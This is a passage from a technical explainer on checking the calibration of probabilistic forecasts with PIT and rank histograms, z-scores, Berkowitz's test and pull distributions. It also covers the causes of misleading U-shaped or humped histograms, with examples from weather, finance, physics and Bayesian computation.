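The formula applies directly to an example from Gneiting and Ranjan. The outcome is the sum of two independent standard normal variables, and the forecaster knows one of them. The right forecast is a normal distribution centred on the known variable with standard deviation 1. Gneiting and Ranjan also try standard deviations of 3/4 and 5/4, which correspond to s = 4/3 and s = 4/5. They leave the variance of the predictive quantiles as an integral, but the formula gives 0.111 for the narrow forecast and 0.064 for the wide one. In their simulation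 of 10,000 cases, the narrow forecasts produced a U, the correct ones a flat histogram and the wide ones a hump.

The variance also explains why averaging forecasts can make intervals too wide. Suppose a forecaster combines several forecasts by averaging their distribution functions with fixed weights. The PIT value of the combination is then the same weighted average of the individual PIT values. If each of these has variance 1/12, their average has a smaller variance unless they are perfectly correlated. Gneiting and Ranjan proved that averaging different forecasts that each have uniform PIT values always produces an overdispersed forecast. When the individual forecasts are too narrow, this widening helps.

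When there are hundreds of histograms, such as one for each point on a map, Thorarinsdottir (2021), in *Forecast evaluation I*, suggests looking at the mean and standard deviation of the PIT values rather than inspecting each histogram. A flat histogram has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29, the square root of 1/12. The standard deviation is higher for a U and lower for a hump, whereas the chi-squared distance from a flat histogram, which *SimCast-S2S* reports, is large for both. The standard deviation can mislead if the mean is far from 0.5.

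### The slope from a constant bias

So far the forecasts have been centred correctly. Suppose now that the errors, measured as the true value minus the predictive mean, average b stated standard deviations. If the temperature forecaster says 20 degrees on days that average 19, the forecasts are one degree too high and b is −0.5. The PIT density becomes

(1/s) × exp{q²/2 − (q − b)²/(2s²)}.

When the stated standard deviation is right (s = 1), the density simplifies to exp(bq − b²/2). Since q increases with u, the density rises from left to right if b is positive and falls if b is negative. For a small bias, the slope of the density at u = 0.5 is about 2.5b.

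**Forecasts that are too high give PIT values near 0 and a histogram that slopes down to the right.** In the temperature example, 21.7% of the values fall in the lowest tenth of the scale and 3.7% in the highest. Forecasts that are too low give values near 1 and a histogram that slopes up. Gneiting and colleagues describe such histograms as triangles, though the exact curve is steeper near the tall end.

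The direction of the bias is easy to get wrong, even in print. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) associates an L-shaped histogram, with its tall bars on the left, with a downward bias of forecasts, and a J-shaped one with an upward bias. This is the reverse of what the derivation gives, unless "bias" refers to the outcomes relative to the forecasts. The direction matters to a shop because demand forecasts that are too high leave unsold goods, while forecasts that are too low leave empty shelves. *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (Wick, Kerzel and colleagues, 2020) shows separate example histograms for an overestimated mean, an underestimated mean, an overestimated variance and an underestimated variance.

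When forecasts are biased and their intervals have the wrong width, the histogram combines a slope with a U or a hump. If the temperature forecasts are half a stated standard deviation too high and s = 1.5, the lowest and highest tenths of the scale hold 30% and 12% of the values. Both shares are above 10%, so the histogram is a lopsided U and still shows that the intervals are too narrow. At s = 1.1, the same bias gives 24% and 5%. The density turns upwards again only in the rightmost 1% of the scale, so an ordinary histogram would show a plain slope. A forecaster may have to correct the bias before a moderate error in the width becomes visible.

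Bias also makes the variance harder to interpret. The mean of the PIT values is Φ(b/√(1 + s²)), which is 0.36 for the forecasts that are one degree too high but have the right standard deviation. Their variance around this mean is 0.075, because many of the values are crowded together at one end. This is below 1/12, so the forecasts are overdispersed by Gneiting and Ranjan's definition. Pion and Vazquez measure dispersion from 1/2 instead of from the mean, and then subtract 1/12, which gives +0.011. A positive value would indicate a U, the opposite result, but they restrict this reading to roughly symmetric histograms.

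The coverage of the 95% intervals in this example is 92.1%, so the intervals do miss too often. Moving them down by one degree would restore the coverage to 95% without making them any wider. (A bias that is upwards in some cases and downwards in others does not produce a slope of this kind, because the slopes can cancel.)

### The wrong tail shape

A forecast can also have the right mean and standard deviation but the wrong shape. Its intervals may then be too wide at one nominal level and too narrow at another. The following table uses normal forecasts with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outcomes have the same mean and standard deviation, but they follow a fat-tailed Laplace distribution in one column and a uniform distribution, which has no tails, in the other.

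| Nominal level | Coverage, fat-tailed outcomes | Coverage, uniform outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61.5% | 38.9% |
| 80% | 83.7% | 74.0% |
| 90% | 90.2% | 95.0% |
| 95% | 93.7% | 100% |
| 99% | 97.4% | 100% |

Fat-tailed outcomes fall very close to the centre or very far from it more often than normally distributed ones, and at moderate distances less often. The 50% intervals are therefore too wide, while the 99% intervals are too narrow and miss more than two and a half times as often as they should. The two errors cancel near the 90% level, so a forecaster who checked only that level would find nothing wrong.

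The ratio of densities gives the shape of the histogram. For the Laplace outcomes, the PIT density is 1.77 in the middle, falls to 0.65 at about 0.08 and 0.92, and then rises steeply toward 0 and 1. Diebold and colleagues found this pattern in simulated data resembling financial returns, with fat-tailed shocks and changing volatility. They issued the same standard normal forecast for 4,000 outcomes, whose overall variance was 1. The histogram had a bump in the middle and a wing on each side, which they likened to a butterfly. When they replaced the normal distribution with one estimated from 4,000 earlier outcomes, the histogram became almost flat, although the forecasts still ignored the changes in volatility.

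A histogram with wide bars can hide the wings. In the Laplace example, the density exceeds 1 only in the middle and in the outermost 1% at each end. With 20 bars, each end bar holds 4.9% of the values, its neighbour 3.3%, and the bars in the middle 8.1%, so the wings are visible but don't rise above the 5% expected from a correct forecast. With ten bars, the shares from one end to the middle are 8.2%, 7.0%, 8.6%, 11.1% and 15.1%. This looks like a hump, and most people would conclude that the intervals are too wide. That is true of the 50% intervals, but the 99% intervals are already too narrow and would miss even more outcomes if the forecaster narrowed the distribution in response. The variance of the PIT values, about 0.068, also indicates overdispersion and so doesn't reveal the problem.

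Uniform outcomes cause the opposite confusion. With ten bars, the end bars hold 13.0% each and the middle ones 7.3% each, which looks like the U of a forecast that is too narrow. Yet the 95% intervals contain every outcome. The difference is visible with twenty bars, where the end bars hold only 2.5% each and their neighbours 10.5%, because the outcomes often reach the outer part of the forecast but never fall more than 1.73 standard deviations from its centre.

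When outcomes are skewed, an interval can have nearly the right coverage but miss mostly on one side. Thorarinsdottir includes normal forecasts of outcomes that follow a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed with a long right tail. If the normal forecast has the right mean and standard deviation, its 95% intervals contain the outcome 95.5% of the time, but 4.4% of the outcomes are above the interval and only 0.1% are below it. In a ten-bar histogram, the lowest bar holds 5.5% of the values, the next two about 14% each, and the highest 10.3%. The interval is therefore too narrow for a river engineer who cares about the upper limit and too wide for someone who cares about the lower limit.

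## What the pattern means for z-scores

A PIT histogram shows whether intervals are too narrow or too wide, but a forecaster who wants to correct them needs to know by how much. For normal forecasts the z-scores give the answer. If the forecast is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

F(y) = Φ((y − μ)/σ) = Φ(z),

so the PIT value is the normal probability of the z-score. PIT values below 0.1 or above 0.9 correspond to z-scores more than 1.28 away from zero. When the forecasts are unbiased, a U-shaped histogram means that too many z-scores are far from zero and that their standard deviation is above 1. A hump means that it is below 1.

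This standard deviation is the error ratio s. If s is 2, the stated standard errors are half as large as they should be, and if s is 0.5, they are twice as large.

The z-scores also separate bias from width, which the histogram combines. Forecasts that are half a stated standard deviation too high, with s = 1.1, produce a histogram that looks like a plain slope. Their z-scores have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so both faults are visible if there are enough cases to estimate the two numbers well.

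### Standardised errors and normal scores

When the forecast isn't normal, there are two quantities that people easily confuse. One is the z-score, or standardised error, which needs only the mean and standard deviation of the forecast. The other is the normal score,

n = Φ⁻¹(F(y)),

which is the PIT value converted to the matching point of a standard normal distribution. For a normal forecast the two are equal.

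Correct forecasts give z-scores with mean 0 and variance 1. Each forecast's error has mean zero and its squared error has mean σ², so dividing the error by σ gives a mean square of 1 for any σ. The z-scores need not be normal, because they have the same shape as the forecast. A skewed forecast gives skewed z-scores even when it is correct. Normal scores are computed from PIT values, which are uniform when a continuous forecast is correct, so they are then standard normal whatever the forecast's shape.

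The bus forecast from the first section is an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 10 minutes. A wait of 4 minutes has a z-score of −0.6 and a normal score of −0.44. A wait of 40 minutes has a z-score of 3 but a normal score of only 2.09, because long waits are more likely under this forecast than under a normal one with the same mean and standard deviation. If the forecast is correct, 1.8% of the z-scores are above 3, about 14 times the share in a standard normal distribution. None are below −1, because a wait can't be negative, but 16% of standard normal values are.

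Suppose the forecasts are perfect, but an analyst assumes normality and calculates Φ(z) instead of F(y). A ten-bar histogram of the Φ(z) values looks badly wrong, with an empty lowest bar, 15% and 23% of the values in the next two, and 10% in the highest.

When forecasts are wrong, the standard deviations of the z-scores and the normal scores can even lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the forecast is a fat-tailed Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and the outcomes are normal with a standard deviation of 0.9. The z-scores then have a standard deviation of 0.9, which suggests that the intervals are too wide, but the normal scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1, which suggests intervals that are too narrow.

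| Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 37.6% |
| 80% | 70.7% |
| 90% | 86.9% |
| 95% | 95.9% |
| 99% | 99.98% |

Both are correct for some of the intervals. Much of the t distribution's variance comes from rare extreme values, so its central part is narrow for its standard deviation. The intervals up to the 90% level are therefore too narrow, and the 95% and 99% intervals are too wide. The normal scores agree with the PIT histogram because they are the PIT values on another scale. With 2 degrees of freedom, the forecast's standard deviation would be infinite and the z-score would not exist, but the normal score still would.

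Normal scores have a limited range when the forecast is a set of draws. With 100 draws, a true value just above the highest draw has the same rank as one far above it, so the most extreme normal scores are usually only about 2.3 to 3. If a normal posterior is three times too narrow, the z-scores have a standard deviation of about 3, but normal scores calculated from the ranks have a standard deviation of only about 2. Z-scores are therefore the better measure of a large error in width if the posterior is roughly normal.

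### Berkowitz's test

Normal scores make it possible to test forecasts with the standard methods for normal data. Berkowitz (1999) proposed such a test for banks in *Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models*. Banks forecast their value-at-risk, a loss that they should exceed on only, say, 1% of days. Regulators had traditionally counted the days when losses exceeded this value. In a year of 250 trading days, a correct 1% forecast produces two or three such days on average, which is too few to judge the model. A bank that forecasts the whole distribution can calculate a normal score for every day and use all 250 scores in the test.

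For one-step-ahead forecasts, correct scores are independent as well as standard normal. Berkowitz compares this ideal with a model in which each score may depend on the one before it:

nₜ − μ = ρ(nₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ,

where εₜ is normal with mean zero and variance σ². Correct forecasts have μ = 0, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0. A value of μ other than zero indicates bias, σ² indicates the wrong width, and ρ indicates dependence between successive scores. The test fits all three parameters to the scores and calculates

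LR = 2 × [L(μ̂, σ̂², ρ̂) − L(0, 1, 0)],

where L is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the observed scores, and the hats mark the fitted values. In large samples, correct forecasts give LR a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, so it exceeds 7.81 about one time in twenty.

If the analyst leaves out dependence by setting ρ to zero, the statistic for T cases simplifies to

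LR = T × (μ̂² + σ̂² − 1 − ln σ̂²),

with 2 degrees of freedom and a 5% threshold of 5.99. For 100 unbiased cases whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, LR is 7.5 and the test rejects the forecasts. At 1.1, LR is 1.9 and it does not.

Berkowitz tried the full test on simulated stock options, using forecasts from a linear approximation to the option price. With 100 observations, the test rejected these faulty forecasts in 88% of the simulations. Tests that used only days when the loss exceeded a 5% value-at-risk rejected them in less than 1%. The full test also rejected correct forecasts in 7% to 11% of simulations, depending on the sample size, instead of the intended 5%.

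Berkowitz's test checks the mean, variance and first-order dependence of the z-scores, but not whether they are normal. In *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests*, De Raaij and Raunig (2002) simulated 10,000 series of financial returns with changing volatility and fat-tailed shocks, and issued normal forecasts that tracked the volatility correctly. Berkowitz's test rejected these forecasts only 2% to 3% of the time, less often than it should reject correct ones. The Jarque–Bera test, which looks for skewness and fat tails, rejected them at least 99% of the time.

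On 1,000 daily forecasts for the S&P 500 share index between 1998 and 2002, a volatility model with normal shocks also passed Berkowitz's test easily, with a p-value of 0.76, but failed the Jarque–Bera test. For normal forecasts, the normal scores are the z-scores, so their variance is 1 if the forecast variance is right, however fat the tails of the outcomes are. A PIT histogram of such forecasts can have the butterfly shape that Diebold and colleagues found.

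Berkowitz also proposed a version of the test that uses only the scores in the tail of large losses, including their sizes. Dowd's *A moments-based procedure for evaluating risk forecasting models* instead combines tests of the first four moments of the scores, which include skewness and tail weight.

The guide *Goodness of Fit of Probabilistic Regression Models* recommends a Q–Q plot, which compares the sorted normal scores with the values expected from a normal distribution. According to the guide, the outer bars of a PIT histogram average over many points and can hide faults far out in the tails. For example, PIT values of 0.999 and 0.99999 fall in the same bar of any ordinary histogram, but their normal scores are 3.09 and 4.26.

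### Pull distributions in particle physics

Particle physicists routinely make the same check under another name. They simulate a dataset with a known true value, run the fit that they will use on the real data, and calculate

pull = (fitted value − true value) / stated uncertainty.

The pull is the z-score with its sign reversed, so its standard deviation has the same meaning, but a positive mean indicates estimates that are too high. Physicists usually generate hundreds of simulated datasets, which they call pseudoexperiments, and fit a normal curve to the pulls. *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Pulls* (Demortier and Lyons, 2008), a note first written for an experiment at Fermilab, describes several definitions of the pull and mentions its older name, "stretch".

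*Measurement of masses in the t t-bar system by kinematic endpoints* (2013) gives a typical result for a measurement of the top quark's mass. In 150 pseudoexperiments, the pulls had a mean of 0.15 ± 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.92 ± 0.06. A standard deviation of 0.92 would mean that the stated uncertainties are about 9% too large, but it is only 1.3 standard errors from 1, so they may well be right.

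Some physicists use the pull width to correct their results. In *Amplitude analysis of the B+ → D+D−K+ decay* (2020), researchers at CERN's LHCb experiment generated pseudoexperiments from their best fit to the real data. They subtracted the average error from each fitted parameter and multiplied its stated uncertainty by the pull width. For one parameter, an average error of 0.009 and a pull width of 0.945 changed the result from 0.515 ± 0.068 to 0.506 ± 0.064.

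*Angular analysis of the decay Λb0 → Λ(1520)μ+μ−* (2026) applied this check to data in which one quantity should be zero. The researchers first used about 43,000 candidate decays, then resampled the data 1,000 times to make datasets of about 120 candidates, the size of the rare signal they wanted to measure. The pulls had the right width in both cases, but many fits to the small datasets failed to converge, so a good pull distribution doesn't mean that the fit works every time.

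The pull width also predicts the coverage. Physicists usually quote an uncertainty of one standard deviation, so the interval has a nominal level of 68% and contains the true value when the pull is between −1 and 1. If the pulls are normal with mean zero, these intervals contain the true value 85% of the time when the pulls' standard deviation is 0.7, and about half the time when it is 1.5.

This rule can still hold for a skewed distribution if the pull uses separate upper and lower uncertainties. *A Systematic Study of Projection Biases in Weak Lensing Analysis* (2021), a cosmology paper, divides the error by the lower uncertainty when the estimate is too high and by the upper one when it is too low. A pull between −1 and 1 then still means that the true value is inside the interval.

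Most pseudoexperiments use one fixed set of true values, usually the best fit to the real data. This properly tests classical confidence intervals, but an exact Bayesian posterior can fail the test, as in the examples with fixed true values above. Physicists also use "pull" for a different quantity, which compares a measurement with its adjusted value after a fit. *Kinematic Fit for the Radiative Bhabha Calibration of BaBar's Electromagnetic Calorimeter* warns that an abnormal distribution of these pulls may come from shifted measurements rather than wrong uncertainties.

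### From z-scores to a widening factor

Cai and colleagues apply the same kind of correction to Bayesian posteriors from fast approximate algorithms, whose intervals are often too narrow. They run SBC on the approximation and calculate the z-score of each true value. The standard deviation of these z-scores, s_z, is the widening factor. They then fit the approximation to the real data and replace each posterior draw by

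posterior mean + s_z × (draw − posterior mean).

One correction multiplies the posterior standard deviation by s_z, the standard deviation of the z-scores. Applying it to the simulated datasets would divide every z-score by s_z, making their standard deviation exactly 1. If the mean z-score is not zero, a further term can shift the posterior by that many standard deviations.

Their second method matches coverage directly. For a chosen level, such as 90%, it tries many factors and keeps the one with which the intervals contain the true value in closest to 90% of the simulated datasets. The factor can differ between levels. The z-score method needs no search and is more stable at extreme levels, where coverage depends on a few misses.

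Cai and colleagues first tested both methods on the normal model with a standard normal prior. They deliberately made the posterior standard deviation three times too small, which means the 95% intervals contain the true value only 49% of the time. The z-score method gave a factor of 3.08, close to the correct value of 3.

The second test used the eight-schools model, a small, standard hierarchical model that estimates an effect for each of eight schools and an overall mean. The model was fitted by automatic differentiation variational inference (ADVI), which searches a simpler family of distributions for the best approximation to the posterior. With 1,000 simulated datasets and 1,000 posterior draws for each, the z-scores of the overall mean gave a factor of 2.48.

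| Nominal level | Narrowed posterior: factor from coverage | Narrowed posterior: coverage after widening by 3.08 | Eight schools: factor from coverage | Eight schools: coverage after widening by 2.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.17 | 47.5% | 2.46 | 50.5% |
| 80% | 3.07 | 79.6% | 2.56 | 78.8% |
| 90% | 2.98 | 90.9% | 2.41 | 90.9% |
| 95% | 3.10 | 95.1% | 2.41 | 95.8% |

The two methods agree well, and the single factor from the z-scores gives nearly the right coverage at every level. (For eight schools, the paper prints a coverage of 98.7% for the 90% intervals widened by 2.41. This must be a misprint, since widening them by 2.48 gives 90.9%.)

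The factor of 2.48 is larger than the difference in width alone would suggest. The ADVI posteriors were only about half as wide as those Cai and colleagues obtained with a slower, more accurate sampling algorithm. (The text has "twice as wide", but the widening factors only make sense if they were narrower.) The ADVI posteriors were also off-centre, by an amount that varied between datasets and averaged about zero, so doubling their width would not be enough.

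These shifts add to the errors. The distance from the ADVI mean to the true value is the distance from the reference mean to the true value, plus the shift. If the reference posterior is exact, the first part averages zero for any given dataset, so it is uncorrelated with the shift and the two variances add. Let the reference standard deviation be 1, the ADVI standard deviation 1/2, and the standard deviation of the shifts d. The z-scores then have a standard deviation of

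2 × √(1 + d²).

This equals 2.48 when d is about 0.73, so shifts of roughly three quarters of a reference standard deviation would be enough to explain the result.

When widened by 2.48, the ADVI intervals are about 1.24 times as wide as the reference intervals and have nearly the right coverage on average. They need the extra width because their centres are less accurate. A constant shift would not help, since the ADVI posterior is too high for some datasets and too low for others.

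### One factor for all interval levels

Multiplying by a single factor changes the width of every central interval in the same proportion. This is the right correction if the forecast distribution has the right shape and only its scale is wrong. In the fat-tailed Laplace example from the previous section, the normal forecasts have the right variance, so the z-scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the z-score method leaves the intervals unchanged. To get the right coverage, the 50% intervals would have to be multiplied in width by 0.73 and the 99% intervals by 1.26.

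Cai and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the right factor may also vary between datasets. Their correction is an average over the prior, so it may be wrong for the statistician's dataset. It also corrects one parameter at a time and doesn't repair the joint distribution of several.

A more flexible correction transforms the PIT values directly. Widening a normal forecast by a factor s changes each PIT value u to Φ(Φ⁻¹(u)/s), but many other curves from 0 to 1 are possible. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, use curves with more parameters, including splines, and update them as new outcomes arrive. The ideal curve is the cumulative distribution function of the PIT values, which can correct each level by a different amount. It has to be estimated from past outcomes, though, and a poor enough estimate can make the forecasts worse. In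 Wu and Griffin's applications to exchange rates and US inflation, accuracy improved most clearly where the original forecasts were poorly calibrated.

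## U-shapes and humps that interval width does not cause

The approximate posteriors for the eight-schools model needed extra widening because their centres were also wrong. Errors in the centre can produce a U-shaped histogram even if the stated width is right. Noisy observations, small samples and some common ways of calculating PIT values can also produce a U, while testing a model on the data it was fitted to tends to produce a hump. In these cases, rescaling the intervals may flatten the histogram without correcting the fault.

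### Biases that cancel on average

Suppose the temperature forecaster always states a standard deviation of 2 degrees, which is right for the scatter around the correct centre. The forecasts are 2 degrees too high in summer and 2 degrees too low in winter, so their average bias over the year is zero. Such an error, which differs between situations, is called a conditional bias. Half the z-scores now come from a normal distribution with mean −1 and half from one with mean +1, both with standard deviation 1. The share of PIT values in the lowest tenth of the scale is

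½ × [Φ(−1.28 + 1) + Φ(−1.28 − 1)] = ½ × (0.389 + 0.011) = 0.20,

and the highest tenth holds the same share. From either end to the middle, the ten bars hold 20.0%, 9.8%, 7.5%, 6.5% and 6.1% of the values. Unbiased forecasts with an error ratio of 1.5 give 19.6%, 9.1%, 7.6%, 7.0% and 6.7%. It would take thousands of cases to tell the two histograms apart.

Hamill's *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warned meteorologists about this ambiguity, and also about flat histograms from unreliable ensembles. The U still correctly shows that the intervals are too narrow for the errors that occur, since the 95% intervals in the example contain the true temperature only 83% of the time. If nobody can tell in advance which way a forecast is wrong, wider intervals are the right response, as they were for the eight schools.

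Here, though, the bias depends on the season, so widening the intervals is a worse fix than removing the bias. To reach 95% coverage, the forecaster would have to widen the 95% intervals from 7.8 to 10.6 degrees. Nearly all the summer misses would still be on the low side and nearly all the winter misses on the high side. Widening the 50% intervals by the same factor would give them only 44% coverage. Removing the seasonal bias gives the right coverage at every level with the original widths.

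To find a conditional bias, the forecaster can draw a separate histogram for each season. In summer, 39% of the PIT values fall in the lowest tenth of the range and 1% in the highest, so the histogram has a steep slope rather than a U shape. The groups have to depend on something known when the forecast was issued, such as the season, the place or the forecast itself. Grouping by the outcome creates slopes even when the forecasts are perfect. For example, if a correct forecaster issues the same distribution every day, all the days warmer than that distribution's median have PIT values above 0.5.

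Hamill and Scheuerer (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Weather Prediction System Initialization*, separated systematic error from random error without a histogram. They compared the initial temperatures in the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' 2018 forecasts for the contiguous United States with temperature maps they made from 1,118 weather stations. At each grid point, they smoothed the daily differences over time, with a weighting scale of ten days. They treated the smooth part as systematic error and the remainder as random. If the ensemble has the right spread, the variance of the random part should equal the ensemble variance plus the error variance of the station-based map.

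Systematic errors of 1 degree or more were common, especially in the mountainous West, and ECMWF's temperatures were mostly too low. After removing these errors, Hamill and Scheuerer found signs of too much spread in some areas and too little in others. The reference maps were uncertain in the West, so the result there was hard to interpret.

A U caused by correlation between ensemble members is a real sign of too little spread, although it was once thought to be misleading. Suppose each member varies as much over the years as the real temperature does, with variance 1, but the members have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and only 0.6 with the truth. In a large ensemble, the members vary around their mean with a variance of 0.2. The truth varies around that mean with a variance of 1 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.6, so s is √3, or 1.73. The histogram is U-shaped because the members differ too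 little from one another on any given day. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues (2011) report that they recommended abandoning the rank histogram because of such cases in an earlier version of the paper, but retracted this advice after Wilks showed that the histogram measures the ensemble's spread correctly despite the correlations.

### Errors in the observations

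Forecasters usually compare a forecast with a measurement, which has an error of its own. If the forecast describes the true temperature correctly with standard deviation σ, and the thermometer adds an independent error with standard deviation τ, the differences between reading and forecast have variance σ² + τ². The apparent error ratio is therefore

s = √(1 + τ²/σ²).

Thermometer error has the largest effect on the most accurate forecasts. An error of half a degree hardly matters for tomorrow's forecast, which has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, because s is only 1.03. For a one-hour forecast with a standard deviation of half a degree, s is 1.41 and the 95% intervals appear to have 83% coverage.

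Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, showed that measurement noise can produce a U-shaped rank histogram even when the ensemble's spread is about right. They used the Lorenz model, a system of three equations that is a standard example of chaos. In each of 60,000 cases, they chose a true starting state, added noise to imitate an imperfect estimate of it, and added more noise to that estimate to make the ensemble members. They then ran everything forward. When both kinds of noise had the same size, the rank histogram was almost flat. Adding measurement noise to the final true state produced a strong U, very similar to the one from an ensemble whose starting noise was four times too small.

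The fix is to make the forecast describe the measurement instead of the truth. Saetra and colleagues added random noise to each ensemble member, with the same standard deviation τ as the measurement error, which made the histogram flat again. For a normal forecast with standard deviation σ, one can replace σ with √(σ² + τ²) before calculating the PIT value.

Saetra and colleagues applied this to ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of ocean waves, using measurements from buoys and platforms between 1999 and 2002. With 51 members, the measured value should fall outside the ensemble's range 2 times in 52, or 3.8% of the time. For wave heights three days ahead, it fell outside more than 25% of the time. When they added noise equal to 12% of the wave height, their estimate of the measurement error, the share dropped below 10%, so the ensemble was still too narrow, but by much less than it had seemed.

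The share of observations outside the ensemble also changed with forecast range in a way that pointed to measurement error. Before the correction, the share fell to about 15% at ten days, as the formula implies when σ grows and τ stays the same. After the correction, it was about the same at every forecast range.

The result depends on a good estimate of τ. Suppose a forecaster states a standard deviation of 1 degree, but the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees and the thermometer errors 0.5. With the right correction, s is √(2.5/1.25) = 1.41, so the histogram still shows that the intervals are too narrow. If the forecaster wrongly assumes a thermometer error of 1.2 degrees, s becomes √(2.5/2.44) = 1.01 and the histogram looks flat.

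### Small ensembles

Some forecasters summarise an ensemble by fitting a normal curve to its members and calculate PIT values from the curve. With few members, this produces a U even if the ensemble is perfect. Let the true value Y and the m members be independent draws from the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The mean of the members has an error of its own, so Y differs from it with variance σ²(1 + 1/m). The members' sample standard deviation d is also uncertain and is often too small. Together, these two effects mean that

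(Y − mean of members) / (d × √(1 + 1/m))

follows a fat-tailed Student-t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Members | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals | Share in each outer tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.2% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 90.6% | 12.6% |
| 20 | 92.9% | 11.3% |
| 50 | 94.2% | 10.5% |

The intervals from the fitted curve are too narrow, but the ensemble's spread is right, so a weather centre that made the members differ more would make a good ensemble worse. The rank histogram avoids this problem because a perfect ensemble gives uniform ranks for any number of members. A forecaster who needs an interval can use the t distribution instead of the normal distribution. For five members, the 95% interval then extends 3.04 sample standard deviations on either side of the mean instead of 1.96.

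### Percentiles from a shared reference sample

An ensemble provides new members for every forecast, but banks often have only one set of past returns or losses and find the percentile of each new outcome within it. The European Central Bank recommends checks based on such percentiles for banks' internal risk models. According to *Why Empirical p-Values Are Not Uniform* (Lis, 2026), the usual tests of uniformity are invalid for these percentiles even if the new outcomes follow the same distribution as the past ones.

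The reference sample differs from the true distribution by chance, and the same difference affects the quantile of every new outcome. With 252 reference values, about a year of trading days, the probability that a new outcome falls below the sample's tenth percentile is 10% on average, but it varies between reference samples with a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points. If the reference year happened to contain few extreme values, both end bars of the histogram will be too tall, and collecting more outcomes won't level them.

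With n reference values and N new outcomes, Lis finds that the chance variation in the percentiles' cumulative distribution is proportional to

√(1/N + 1/n),

whereas an ordinary test allows only for √(1/N). If N and n are equal, the variation is 1.41 times what the test assumes. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the observed cumulative distribution and the uniform one. In large samples with N = n, a version designed to reject 5% of correct models would reject about 31% of them.

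The errors average out if each outcome has its own independent reference sample, as in a rank histogram, so *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit* (2021) specifies a separate sample for each case. If only one sample is available, it should be much larger than the number of outcomes. Otherwise the analyst can use a two-sample test, which allows for chance variation in both the sample and the outcomes.

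Rolling windows have the opposite effect. A bank may compare each outcome with the preceding 252, so today's outcome becomes part of the reference sample for tomorrow's. In Lis's simulations, the percentiles were more evenly spread than independent ones would be. When the number of outcomes was close to the window length, the test statistic from these percentiles was almost uncorrelated with the one from the exact percentiles.

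### Autocorrelated draws

Bayesian software often samples the posterior with a Markov chain, in which each draw starts from the one before it. Successive draws therefore resemble each other, and a hundred of them may contain only as much information as ten independent ones. This resemblance puts false spikes at the ends of a rank histogram.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 100 draws consist of ten independent values, each repeated ten times. The true value is below all ten with probability 1/11, so the lowest rank occurs 9.1% of the time, instead of the 1.0% (1/101) expected from 100 independent draws. The highest rank is equally common. In real chains the draws usually drift instead of repeating exactly, which spreads the middle ranks more smoothly. But if the true value lies outside the range the draws have reached, its rank is still the lowest or the highest.

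The usual remedy is thinning, which means running the chain for longer and keeping only, say, every tenth or hundredth draw. Talts and colleagues chose the spacing using the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would estimate the posterior mean equally well. If 10,000 draws have an effective sample size of 100, you would keep every hundredth. Thinning this way removed the spikes in their experiments, although it doesn't guarantee that the remaining draws are independent.

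Thinning leaves nearly independent draws, which should give uniform ranks if the posterior is correct, so the statistician knows what histogram to expect. It doesn't make the quantile of an individual true value more accurate. If 13% of the 10,000 draws are below the true value, then roughly 13% of the 100 remaining draws will be too. Thinning also helps to identify the cause of a U, because spikes from autocorrelation shrink as the spacing between the draws increases, but a U from a posterior that is too narrow remains.

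### Data used twice

A model usually fits the observations used to estimate it more closely than new ones, so PIT values calculated from the estimation data tend to cluster in the middle.

Suppose n observations come from a normal distribution with known standard deviation σ and unknown mean. With a flat prior, the predictive distribution for a new observation is centred on the sample mean and has variance σ²(1 + 1/n), which includes the uncertainty about the mean. The existing observations have helped to determine the sample mean, so they are closer to it on average, with variance σ²(1 − 1/n). The error ratio is therefore

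s = √((1 − 1/n) / (1 + 1/n)) = √((n − 1) / (n + 1)).

For five observations, s is 0.82, so each outer tenth of the histogram holds only 5.8% of the values and the 95% intervals appear to have 98.4% coverage. For 100 observations, s is 0.99 and the hump is too small to see.

Large datasets can have the same problem if the model is complex. In a linear regression with p coefficients and equally influential observations, 1/n in the formula becomes p/n, so a regression with 20 coefficients and 100 observations also has an s of 0.82. If the stated σ in this regression is 18% too small, the two errors cancel and the histogram is flat, which conceals the fault in σ.

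**Leave-one-out PIT values avoid this by predicting each observation from all the others.** In the notation of Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, the value for observation i is

P(ỹᵢ ≤ yᵢ | y₋ᵢ),

where y₋ᵢ stands for all the observations except yᵢ, and ỹᵢ is a new value drawn from the model's prediction. In the normal example, both the prediction and the actual error then have variance σ²(1 + 1/(n − 1)), so s is exactly 1.

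Refitting the model n times can be slow, so one can instead fit it once and weight each posterior draw θ in proportion to 1/p(yᵢ | θ), which removes the influence of observation i. A few draws may receive most of the weight, so Tesso and Vehtari use a version that smooths the largest weights and includes a check for when the approximation is unreliable. For a time series, predicting each outcome only from earlier ones is more natural and also avoids using the data twice.

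Leave-one-out PIT values are not independent, because each observation helps to predict all the others. In the normal example, the leave-one-out errors are n/(n − 1) times the distances from the sample mean, so they add up to zero. With only two observations, the PIT values add up to 1. This dependence makes the histogram flatter than one from independent values, so standard tests of uniformity reject too rarely.

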